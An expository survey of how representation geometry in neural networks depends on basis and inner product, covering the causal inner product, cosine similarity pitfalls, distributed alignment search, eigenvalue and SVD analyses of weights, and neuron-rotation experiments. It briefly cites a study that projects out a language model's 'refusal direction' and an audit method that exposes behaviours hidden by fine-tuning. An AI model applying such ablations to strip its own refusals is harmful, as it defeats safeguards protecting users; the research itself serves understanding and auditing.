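Park and colleagues treat a concept as something that can vary on its own, such as male versus female. They estimate its direction by averaging differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king"). Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and English versus French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English versus French is not separable from English versus Russian. A causal inner product puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles.

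Such an inner product, written uᵀMv, also converts probes into steering vectors. The difference between two words' unembedding vectors acts as a probe on contexts, since its dot product with λ(x) is the log-odds of one word over the other. If g is a concept's unembedding direction, Mg is its steering vector.

To find M, Park and colleagues assume that a causal inner product exists and that there are enough mutually separable concepts for their directions to form a basis. They also assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is unrelated to its value on a separable one. For example, learning that the word is French tells us little about its gender. These assumptions still leave one positive number per dimension undetermined. Without a principle for choosing them, Park and colleagues set them all to 1, which gives

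M = Cov(γ)⁻¹,

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

Changing the basis doesn't affect this inner product, because the covariance changes too. If the covariance is the identity, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. After we multiply the first coordinate by 3, the vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), the covariance becomes diag(9, 1), and the inner product is still 9/9 − 1 = 0. But any inner product defined by the inverse of a full-rank covariance matrix is invariant in this way, so the invariance doesn't show that M captures meaning.

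Park and colleagues tested M on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, but related ones, such as different verb forms, were not. The French–Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender direction didn't. In a steering test with prompts such as "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" and hardly changed "King" relative to "king". The steering test adds little new evidence because the scores are linear in λ(x), so the change for "King" is the inner product of the gender direction with γ("King") − γ("king").

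The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well on LLaMA-2, but not on Gemma-2B. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* suggests that it sometimes works because gradient descent itself can favour solutions with independent concepts almost at right angles.

### Does the causal inner product capture meaning?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that we should expect near-orthogonality anyway. Using this inner product amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors. If the vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening could put all the token vectors at right angles to each other, whatever the tokens meant. Real vocabularies are larger, but even random vectors in d dimensions typically have cosines of only about 1/√d, or 0.016 for LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions.

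They reran the code from a follow-up paper by Park's group with other word lists. Words for joy were almost at right angles to sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", gave the same pattern, and so did an untrained unembedding matrix.

The near-zero values are therefore weak evidence for the causal inner product. The clearly non-zero values between related concepts are better evidence, because chance doesn't explain them.

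Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix matter when concept vectors are whitened before being carried from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat ordinary alignment in 50.3% of cases. With the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, whitening beat it in 51.0%. The real eigenvectors therefore gave no measurable benefit on this task, though the causal inner product could still be useful on others.

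Other researchers have also used the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it to measure how separable languages are inside a model, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to place contexts and tokens in the same space.

The most substantial revision comes from Park's own group. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe to an activation vector a "type mismatch". They replace the fixed matrix Cov(γ) with Cov(γ | λ), which weights each token by its current probability, so the geometry depends on the context. Their method, dual steering, takes small steps Δλ that solve

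Cov(γ | λ)Δλ = εβ,

where β is the probe and ε is a small number. Among all contexts with a given probe score, the exact method finds the one whose output probabilities are closest to the original ones, as measured by KL divergence.

In one example, the goal was to steer Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs. Directly adding the probe moved probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". Dual steering also preserved unrelated probabilities better across the other concepts tested. Direct addition often did well when the direction was a difference between average context vectors, which is already a displacement. The theory covers only vectors that feed into a softmax, but most steering takes place in earlier layers.

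### When a few coordinates dominate the cosine

Even when only rotations are allowed, the cosine between two activation vectors can depend on very little of either vector. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributed to the cosine between pairs of random tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates in each layer. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and one coordinate contributed more than 99% of it.

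The sizes of the coordinates explain this. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two tokens that shared only the large coordinate would still have a cosine of about 0.99.

Removing one coordinate also changed which tokens looked similar. In XLNet's final layer, cosine similarities computed without that coordinate explained only 3% of the variation in the original similarities. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero hardly changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2. A high cosine similarity between two activation vectors is therefore poor evidence that the model treats them alike.

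Timkey and van Schijndel got better agreement with human judgements of word similarity by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average alone wasn't enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also varied a lot. Dividing by standard deviations makes the result depend on the axes. Rotating the vectors first would spread a large coordinate over many others and change the correction, but it wouldn't change the original cosines, which the same direction would still dominate.

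Cosine similarity also depends on the choice of origin. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding 10 to every coordinate raises it to 0.995. *COSMIC* (2025) defends cosine similarity as agnostic about the structure of the space, but this example and the earlier stretch show that it depends on both an origin and an inner product. Steering vectors computed as differences don't depend on the origin, because a shift cancels out.

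Newer work often checks for these effects. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports the average cosine between random activations before and after centring, and compares the cosines of steering vectors with the 1/√d expected by chance, which is 0.014–0.018 for its three models. That baseline assumes random directions are spread evenly in the stored coordinates, so it is too low for vectors that share a few large coordinates.

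### Subspaces and projections

Some concepts need more than one direction. Yao and colleagues give the example of days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, so the computation uses a plane. A subspace does not depend on the choice of basis, since its dimension and whether it contains a given vector stay the same under every invertible change of basis.

Projecting onto a subspace is different, because we have to decide which part of a vector to discard. The usual orthogonal projection discards the part at right angles to the subspace. For example, projecting (1, 0) onto the line through (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5). If we multiply the first coordinate by 3 before projecting, the vector becomes (3, 0) and the line goes through (3, 1), so the projection is (2.7, 0.9). In the old coordinates this is (0.9, 0.9), so rescaling changed the projection even though the vector and the line stayed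 the same.

This affects experiments that remove a direction from a model. Yao and colleagues point to a study of refusal in which Andy Arditi and colleagues added a vector to activations in one experiment and projected out its direction in another. The effect of adding the vector depends on its length, whereas the projection does not depend on length but does require an inner product. Both experiments worked, but they support slightly different claims about a "refusal direction".

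### Distributed alignment search

Researchers can also search for a subspace that plays a particular role in a computation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this. DAS learns a rotation and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each variable in an algorithm, instead of assuming that the variable corresponds to a set of neurons.

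The method tests a rotation by running the network on two inputs, rotating both activation vectors, and copying the chosen coordinates from the second vector into the first. It then rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. If the chosen coordinates hold the variable, the output should match what the algorithm would produce after the same change. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes using gradient descent to search for a good alignment and scoring it by how well the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

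The layer with plural and French features at 45 degrees to the units shows why the rotation helps. An English sentence about dogs has the vector (0.71, 0.71), and a French sentence about one dog has (−0.71, 0.71). Suppose we want to make the English sentence singular by copying the plural value from the French one. Copying the first unit gives (−0.71, 0.71), which also makes the sentence French, and copying the second unit changes nothing. If we rotate both vectors back by 45 degrees, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (0, 0), an English sentence about one dog.

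Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments in two experiments, one on whether two items are equal and one on whether one word entails another. DAS originally required researchers to find the subspace's size by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns the size as well.

A successful swap still doesn't tell us which axes inside the subspace matter. If Π is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace, swapping turns the first vector h into

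h + Π(s − h),

where s is the second vector. This formula contains the subspace but no basis for it, so rotating the axes within the subspace gives exactly the same results. If a two-dimensional subspace holds both number and language, swapping all of it can't show whether the network uses those two axes or two others at 45 degrees to them. To find out, we would have to swap smaller parts separately. Geiger and colleagues did look inside their subspace for entailment, and found that it broke down into parts representing the identities of the words. The subspace for equality didn't break down in this way.

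The formula also shows that DAS depends on an inner product, through Π. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version that replaces the rotation with any learnable invertible function. If that function is linear, the swap depends on both the subspace that holds the variable and the subspace that holds everything else. With a rotation, the first subspace determines the second, because the two must be orthogonal.

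## What do eigenvalues and singular values reveal about a network's weights and activations?

Eigenvalues and singular values can be computed from a weight matrix alone, whereas distributed alignment search has to run the network on many pairs of inputs to find a subspace. Some summaries based on these values don't depend on the basis used for the activations. The best-known one is used to test whether an attention head copies.

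### The eigenvalue test for copying

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues proposed the test in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They studied small transformers with attention heads but no MLP blocks. When a head in a one-layer model attends to an earlier token, its direct effect on the next-token scores is given by a single matrix,

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E.

The factors, from right to left, are the embedding, the head's value and output matrices, and the unembedding. The entry in row i and column j is the change in token i's score when the head puts all its attention on token j. When a copying head attends to a token, it raises that token's own score, so the diagonal entries are large and positive.

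With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a way to summarize it. Suppose Mv = λv, where v gives each token a weight. If λ is positive, attending to this mixture of tokens raises the scores of the same mixture. For example, if v has positive weights on plural words and negative weights on singular words, attending to a plural word tends to raise the scores of other plural words and lower those of singular ones. If λ is negative, the head does the opposite.

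A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex numbers. A head with almost only positive eigenvalues is therefore unlikely to be the result of chance. The notes *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* describe the summary score as the fraction of eigenvalues that are positive. Another version gives more weight to large eigenvalues:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) / (|λ₁| + |λ₂| + …).

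The weighted score is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and close to 0 if they cancel. (Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum.) The two versions can give conflicting results. If the eigenvalues are 10, −1 and −1, only a third of them are positive, but the weighted score is 8/12, or about 0.67.

In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying according to their eigenvalues, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw by reading the largest entries of the matrices. They also applied the test to a two-layer model with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In every induction head, the eigenvalues were strongly positive for both the matching that determines where the head attends and the copying. A later post,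 *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character*, uses the same method to search for copying heads in another small model.

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own scores on average. The matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 2 and 1, which give it a perfect copying score, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own score by 1. This is possible because the eigenvectors, (3, 2) and (1, 1), are only 11 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treated a high copying score as strong evidence, but not proof, of copying.

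### Why the test survives a change of basis

Suppose we multiply every residual-stream vector by an invertible matrix A. To keep the head's computation the same, W_V has to become W_V A⁻¹ and W_O has to become AW_O, as François and Ravera show for rotations. The embedding becomes AW_E and the unembedding W_U A⁻¹. The new token-to-token matrix is

(W_U A⁻¹)(AW_O)(W_V A⁻¹)(AW_E) = W_U W_O W_V W_E.

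So changing the residual stream's basis preserves every entry of M, not only its eigenvalues, because the rows and columns of M stand for tokens and the change doesn't mix them. Changes of basis inside the head cancel between W_O and W_V in the same way. If the model has normalisation layers, we should first fold their gains into the neighbouring matrices, since M would otherwise leave out part of the path.

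The eigenvalues of W_O W_V alone are also invariant, but they show whether the head writes back the residual-stream directions it reads. That can differ from copying tokens, because W_U isn't the inverse of W_E.

Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix directly would be very slow. But the head has only 64 internal dimensions, so we can write M as XY, where X = W_U W_O has 64 columns and Y = W_V W_E has 64 rows. The product in the other order, YX, is only 64 × 64, and it has the same non-zero eigenvalues. To see why, suppose XYv = λv with λ not zero. Multiplying both sides by Y gives

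YX(Yv) = λ(Yv).

The vector Yv can't be zero, because then λv = X(Yv) would be zero as well. So λ is also an eigenvalue of YX, and the same argument works in the other direction. All the other eigenvalues of M, at least 49,936 of them, are zero.

For example, let X be the column (1, 2) and Y the row (3, 1). Then XY has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), with eigenvalues 5 and 0, and YX is the single number 5. Their non-zero singular values differ, however, with √50 (about 7.07) for XY and 5 for YX.

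A library that Elhage and colleagues wrote to speed up their calculations mistakenly applied the same shortcut to a matrix norm, which depends on singular values, and this made one of their diagrams wrong. The corrected diagram showed more connections between heads, and it showed that two induction heads also relied on a head attending to the last several tokens.

### Reading a weight matrix through its singular vectors

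Copying is about whether a head's output resembles its input. When the two differ, the singular value decomposition (SVD) can show what a matrix reads and what it writes. It splits any matrix into a sum,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the dot product of the input with v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs u scaled by the result.

In November 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black used singular value decomposition to look for meaningful directions in GPT-2 models without running them on any text. They decomposed the value-output matrices of the attention heads and the input and output matrices of the MLP blocks. They then applied the unembedding matrix to each singular vector in the residual stream and listed the highest-scoring tokens. Many lists had a clear theme. In one head of layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium, separate directions gave words about fire, frost and animals.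 Random matrices gave no such themes.

They then labelled 960 directions from GPT-2 Medium's MLP input matrices by hand, counting a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted a theme. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth. To cover more models, they had GPT-3 propose a theme for each direction's token list and check its own answer. By this measure, the share typically rose from 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in late ones. However, GPT-3 tended to find themes in meaningless lists. Directions with smaller singular values were also less interpretable according to the hand labels, but not according to GPT-3's.

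Millidge and Black also removed single directions by subtracting σuvᵀ from a weight matrix. After a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the "fire" direction made that word less likely, and removing the "ice" direction made it more likely. Removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, probably because several layers do similar work. The method also failed on query-key matrices. Millidge and Black think this is because these matrices often match tokens by grammar or position, so lists of similar words wouldn't reveal much.

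Xue and Andrzejak (2026) develop the approach for MLP blocks in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, pairing directions that detect something in the input with directions that produce an effect. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the SVD needs no training, but its directions must be orthogonal and can't outnumber the matrix's dimensions, so it can't recover every feature in superposition.

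Decomposing the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V instead of the separate matrices keeps the results from depending on a head's arbitrary internal coordinates. Rotating the residual stream then leaves the token lists unchanged.

In gated MLPs, rescaling neurons can change the top singular direction of the output matrix without changing the block's function. Suppose a block has two neurons with output vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1). The top singular direction is (1, 0). If we divide the second neuron's activation by 10 and multiply its output vector by 10, the block computes the same function, but the top direction is now (0, 1). We can't rescale GPT-2's neurons this way because scaling the input to their nonlinearity, GELU, doesn't scale its output by the same factor. We can't rescale a gate for the same reason.

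### Tracing circuits through singular vectors

Since 2024, researchers have had more success with query-key matrices by using singular vectors to split up attention scores instead of turning them into word lists. If a head's query-key matrix is B = W_QᵀW_K, the score between tokens with residual-stream vectors x and y is

xᵀBy = σ₁(xᵀu₁)(v₁ᵀy) + σ₂(xᵀu₂)(v₂ᵀy) + …

A term is large only if x has a large component along u and y has one along the matching v. If a few terms account for most of the score, we can check which earlier parts of the network wrote along those directions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) did this in GPT-2 and generally found that a small set of earlier heads explained a later head's behaviour. It tested the model on indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a prompt such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave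 a book to" with "Anna".

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, built a general tracing method called ACC on this idea. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved it and called their version ACC++. ACC++ starts from a head that attends strongly from one token to another. It splits each token's residual-stream vector into the outputs of earlier components and projects every output onto every singular vector of the head. Each combination of a component and a singular vector is a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them one by one, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the earlier heads that produced those signals. The whole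 procedure requires only one run of the model.

The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the average circuit shrank from 205 components to 85 and from 639 connections to 154. In Gemma-2 2B, the number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Most signals used only one singular direction. When Franco, Rohr and colleagues gave a model the same task in several languages, it reused many of the same heads, but the signals between them were often specific to one language, a difference that a list of heads would miss.

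A language model described each signal from the text where it was strongest. A signal counted as interpretable if a judge accepted its description more often for such text than for random text. This was true of 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test distinguishes meaningful signals from noise but doesn't show that a description is complete.

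In *Beyond Components* (2025), Ahmad, Joshi and Modi instead used training to find important directions. They gave each singular direction in GPT-2 Small's attention and MLP matrices a weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to keep the model's predictions close to the original while pushing as many weights as possible towards zero. On indirect object identification, the model kept about 9% of the directions. Its top prediction matched the original model's 77% of the time, and its accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the original. On a number-comparison task, it kept about 5% of the directions, but its top prediction matched only 33% of the time, so a small set of directions doesn't always preserve the model's behaviour well.

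The learned selection reproduced the original predictions much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values. In one head, the top direction mostly marked the first token of the text, the 7th separated names from actions, and the 28th responded to names, so a researcher who examined only the top few directions would have missed the last two.

### Why would singular vectors match features?

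The definition of the SVD doesn't guarantee that singular vectors are meaningful. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when they should be. They trained a toy network that stored 20 features in 10 dimensions. Its single attention head had to attend whenever the query token contained one particular feature and the key token contained another. After training, the query-key matrix had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two features. When a head in a larger network had to recognise 20 pairs of features, each pair had its own singular vectors.

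They also proved a formula for the case with one pair. If the query feature has direction x, the matching singular vector is proportional to

Σ⁻¹x,

where Σ is the sum of xxᵀ over all the features that can appear in the query token. This has the same form as the probes that correct for noise, so the singular vectors of a query-key matrix are better understood as readouts than as feature directions. The two coincide if the features are spread evenly in all directions. In the toy network, the average cosine between them stayed above 0.75 even when the features were about as uneven as those in GPT-2.

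We can't check this alignment directly in a real model, because we don't know the model's features in advance. But if it holds, a head that responds to a few features should have attention scores made up of a few large terms. In the Pythia-160M heads examined, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for the attention on a token, and this concentration developed during training.

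As a control, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values the same, and the concentration disappeared. The concentration therefore came from the directions of the singular vectors, not from the singular values. The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values.

### A large singular value can have a small effect

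A singular value measures how much a matrix scales inputs along a particular direction, but the network's inputs may vary little along that direction. Suppose a weight matrix is diag(10, 1), and its two inputs vary independently with variances 0.01 and 100. The outputs then have variances 100 × 0.01 = 1 and 1 × 100 = 100, so the direction with the larger singular value accounts for only about 1% of the total output variance.

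In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) made a similar measurement in Gemma-2 2B, using ordinary text to compare the share of a layer's output along top singular directions with the share along random directions. For the MLP output matrix, the singular directions captured on average only 1.2–1.6 percentage points more than random ones in the five layers they reported. Decomposing blocks of neighbouring neurons separately gave 11–17 points in four of these layers, but no improvement in the last. Their procedure tried several block sizes and kept the best, which favours the block method. The blocks also depend on the arbitrary order in which the model stores its neurons.

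Small singular values can matter too. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1 8B with the spectrum expected of random matrices. Some types of matrix stayed close to it, while others differed substantially in both their largest and smallest singular values. The corresponding singular vectors also overlapped with the main directions of variation in the activations, which suggests that training shaped them.

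The usefulness of the top singular direction can depend on how a model was trained. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and keeps only the top singular direction of each difference, to expose behaviours that the fine-tuning hid. The method succeeded 85–98% of the time on models fine-tuned on synthetic documents, but only 18–38% of the time, close to the baseline, on models fine-tuned on transcripts.

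### Counting dimensions in activations

For activations, the usual spectrum is the list of variances along the principal components, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Researchers often want to reduce this list to a single number that says how many dimensions the activations really use. One choice is the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²).

If k eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, the participation ratio is (kλ)²/(kλ²) = k. If the variance is uneven, the ratio can fall between whole numbers, as with eigenvalues of 3 and 1, which give 16/10 = 1.6. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella used a closely related formula to measure how many terms made up an attention score. Applied to n eigenvalues, their formula equals the participation ratio divided by n.

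Rotating the activations doesn't change the eigenvalues, so it doesn't change the ratio either. Stretching does. Suppose two coordinates vary independently with variance 1. The covariance matrix is diag(1, 1), and the ratio is 2²/2 = 2. If we multiply the first coordinate by 3, the matrix becomes diag(9, 1), and the ratio falls to

(9 + 1)² / (81 + 1) = 100/82 ≈ 1.22.

The activations contain the same information as before, but they now seem to use little more than one dimension. This can happen in an ordinary transformer. If the gains of a normalisation layer are 3 and 1, the participation ratio is 2 just before the gains and 1.22 just after. An attention head without RoPE allows any invertible change of basis, so we could give its keys or values any ratio from just above 1 up to the number of dimensions in which they vary. A participation ratio is therefore meaningful only if we say where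 we recorded the activations and why the units there are comparable.

Even with fixed units, the ratio measures variance, not importance. If one coordinate of a 768-dimensional vector has variance 1,000 and the other 767 vary independently with variance 1, the ratio is about 3.1. Without the large coordinate, it is 767. Timkey and van Schijndel's results for XLNet and GPT-2 showed that dominant coordinates may matter little to the predictions, so a model with a low ratio may still use the remaining dimensions.

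The ratio doesn't count features either. Five independent features of equal variance, arranged as a pentagon in a plane, give a ratio of 2. The seven days of the week, arranged evenly in a circle, also give a ratio of 2 if each day is equally common, though we might call them a single feature.

### Different computations with the same spectrum

A summary of a weight matrix based only on singular values cannot be used to distinguish copying from suppression. The identity matrix I returns every vector unchanged, while −I reverses every vector. As an attention head's token-to-token map, I raises the score of each token the head attends to, and −I lowers it. The singular values of both matrices are all 1, but the eigenvalues of I are all 1 and those of −I are all −1.

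In other cases, eigenvalues miss a large effect. The matrix with rows (0, 100) and (0, 0) turns (0, 1) into (100, 0). If the first token is "Obama" and the second is "Barack", a head with this matrix strongly raises the score of "Obama" when it attends to "Barack". But the eigenvalues satisfy λ² = 0, so both are zero, as they would be for a head that does nothing. The singular values, 100 and 0, show the large effect. The zero eigenvalues correctly indicate that the head doesn't copy, but not what it does instead.

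This matrix's eigenvalues are also sensitive to small changes in its entries. Both are 0, but changing the bottom-left entry from 0 to 0.01 makes them 1 and −1, because they then satisfy λ² = 100 × 0.01. The largest singular value stays at 100.

We can't identify the concepts involved from the eigenvalues and singular values, even when we use both. Suppose one head has the token-to-token matrix diag(5, 0.1) and another has diag(0.1, 5), where the first token is a name and the second is a comma. The first head mainly copies names and the second mainly copies commas, yet they have the same eigenvalues and the same singular values. An invariant summary can therefore explain little. To tell the two heads apart, we have to look at the directions and connect them to something whose meaning we know, such as the tokens.

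## Do single neurons in vision networks mean more than random directions?

We can interpret a direction in a vision network by finding the images, or parts of images, that give the largest values along it. Researchers first did this one neuron at a time, assuming that neuron axes were more useful to examine than other directions, but an early check suggested that they weren't.

### Judging directions by their top images

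Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network hadn't seen in training and computed each one's activation vector in a chosen layer. For each neuron, they listed the images with the highest activations. They then drew random directions in the same layer and listed the images whose vectors had the largest dot products with each direction.

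The top images for single neurons and for random directions both looked meaningful. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The results were similar for AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the layer's space as a whole rather than in its individual units.

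However, Szegedy and colleagues judged the lists by eye, and each list contained only the most extreme images. Our layer with one plural unit and one French unit shows how this can mislead. Along the direction (0.71, 0.71), French sentences with plurals have the highest value, 1.41. A list of them looks coherent, but English plurals and French singulars both have a value of 0.71 along the same direction. Similar images also tend to have similar activation vectors, so the top few images for almost any direction will resemble each other. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis doesn't explain what happens on the rest of the inputs.

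### Scoring neurons against labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image.

In these experiments, a unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, so it has a value at each of many positions in an image. Bau and colleagues ran the network on all the Broden images and set a separate threshold for each unit, which its values exceed at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged the unit's map of values to the size of the image and marked the regions above the threshold. Then they compared these regions with each concept's labelled regions, using the score

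IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them),

with both counts added up over the images. IoU stands for "intersection over union". A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and if it passes for several concepts, it gets the label with the highest score. The score for a whole layer is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects.

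The 0.04 cut-off is lenient. Suppose a unit marks 5,000 pixels, a concept covers 20,000, and 1,000 pixels are in both regions. The IoU is 1,000/24,000, or about 0.042, so the unit passes even though 80% of the pixels it marks are outside the concept.

Human raters partly supported the labels. For AlexNet units that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37%, compared with 82%. As a further check, the longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), reports that a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect when its input contains no colour.

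### Rotating 256 units

Bau and colleagues used the score to compare two hypotheses. The first, in line with Szegedy and colleagues, is that most directions in the layer match some concept, so neurons match concepts no more than other directions do. The second is that such matches are unusual and that training aligns concepts with the neuron axes.

They tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They drew a random rotation Q, applied it to the recorded activations, and scored the 256 new coordinates the same way as the original units. Each new coordinate mixes all the old ones, with weights typically around 1/16. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. If concepts lay along most directions, the rotation should have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many.

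They also rotated the activations gradually. A rotation in many dimensions turns a set of separate planes, each by its own angle. The partial rotation Q^α turns the same planes by a fraction α of those angles, so α = 0 leaves the axes in place and α = 1 gives the full rotation. In our two-unit layer, a third of the 45-degree turn is 15 degrees, and each new axis is still 0.97 of one old axis plus or minus 0.26 of the other. Under the first hypothesis, the number of detectors should stay about the same for every α. Instead, it fell as α increased, so the loss grew with distance from the neuron axes.

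The rotation doesn't remove any information, since applying Qᵀ recovers the original activations. To check whether later layers could also learn from rotated activations, Zhou and colleagues froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after its last convolutional layer, then reset and retrained the later layers. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. Brown and colleagues found a large loss because they rotated values just before a nonlinearity, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' experiment the next layer's weights can undo the rotation.

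Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which started with more. They also found a random combination of units whose top images all seemed to show heads, but whose IoU for heads over the whole dataset was low. Such a direction can look meaningful in the test Szegedy and colleagues used.

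### Removing the ReLU

These experiments show that the neuron axes are unusual but don't explain why. Godfrey and colleagues suspected the activation function, because ReLU allows neurons to be reordered and rescaled but not rotated. They repeated the rotation experiment on three image classifiers. The first was a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU after adding each block's output to its input. The second was a ResNet-50 they trained without this final ReLU, which still reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at this point.

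The share of units that passed as detectors fell with rotation in the standard ResNet-50, as it did in AlexNet. It stayed about the same in the version without the final ReLU and rose in ConvNeXt. Godfrey and colleagues measured the share of all units that passed, so repeated labels can't explain the difference, although they might explain a difference in the number of unique detectors.

The two ResNets provide the best evidence because they have nearly the same design and learned the same task, but only the one with the ReLU lost detectors when rotated. If image classification by itself aligned concepts with single units, both should have lost detectors. Without the ReLU, less in the architecture favors the axes of single units over other directions at this point in the network.

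Both models without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in every basis, so rotation had fewer to remove, which could partly explain the flat result. A missing ReLU can explain why rotation doesn't reduce interpretability, but not why rotation would increase it, as it did in ConvNeXt, where the stored axes were less interpretable than random ones. Godfrey and colleagues saw the same rise in a layer inside the residual blocks of their modified ResNet-50, and called it surprising.

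Batch normalisation, which standardises each channel during training, also seems to affect the number of detectors. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, the number fell substantially, although accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%. They suggest that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. This is only a guess, since batch normalisation treats each channel separately and so doesn't allow free rotation.

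### Moving the special directions

In an ordinary network, the stored axes are also the axes along which the activation function works, so we can't tell which of the two matters. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated them by building activation functions that work along other directions. Ordinary tanh applies to each coordinate. If b₁, …, bₙ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the function

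tanh(x·b₁)b₁ + … + tanh(x·bₙ)bₙ

does the same along the directions b instead. The experiments used a more general version that also allows more or fewer directions, spread out as evenly as possible.

Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short activation vector and then reconstruct the image from it. To limit other influences on the axes, Bird used plain gradient descent with momentum rather than Adam, and no normalisation. The main experiments also had no activation function before the recorded layer, so none could reshape the recorded activations directly. Any clustering there must therefore come from how training adapted the weights to the activation functions in later layers.

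The method takes two special directions and rotates a cone through the plane that contains them. At each angle, it records the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone. In the main experiment, this meant vectors within about 26 degrees of the cone's centre. If the vectors cluster around the special directions, the fraction peaks when the cone points in those directions.

There was no such pattern before training, but afterward the peaks usually lined up with the activation function's special directions. Bird found no comparable pattern when sweeping the cone between the stored axes or between random directions instead. So the clusters followed the activation function, and the stored axes weren't special in themselves.

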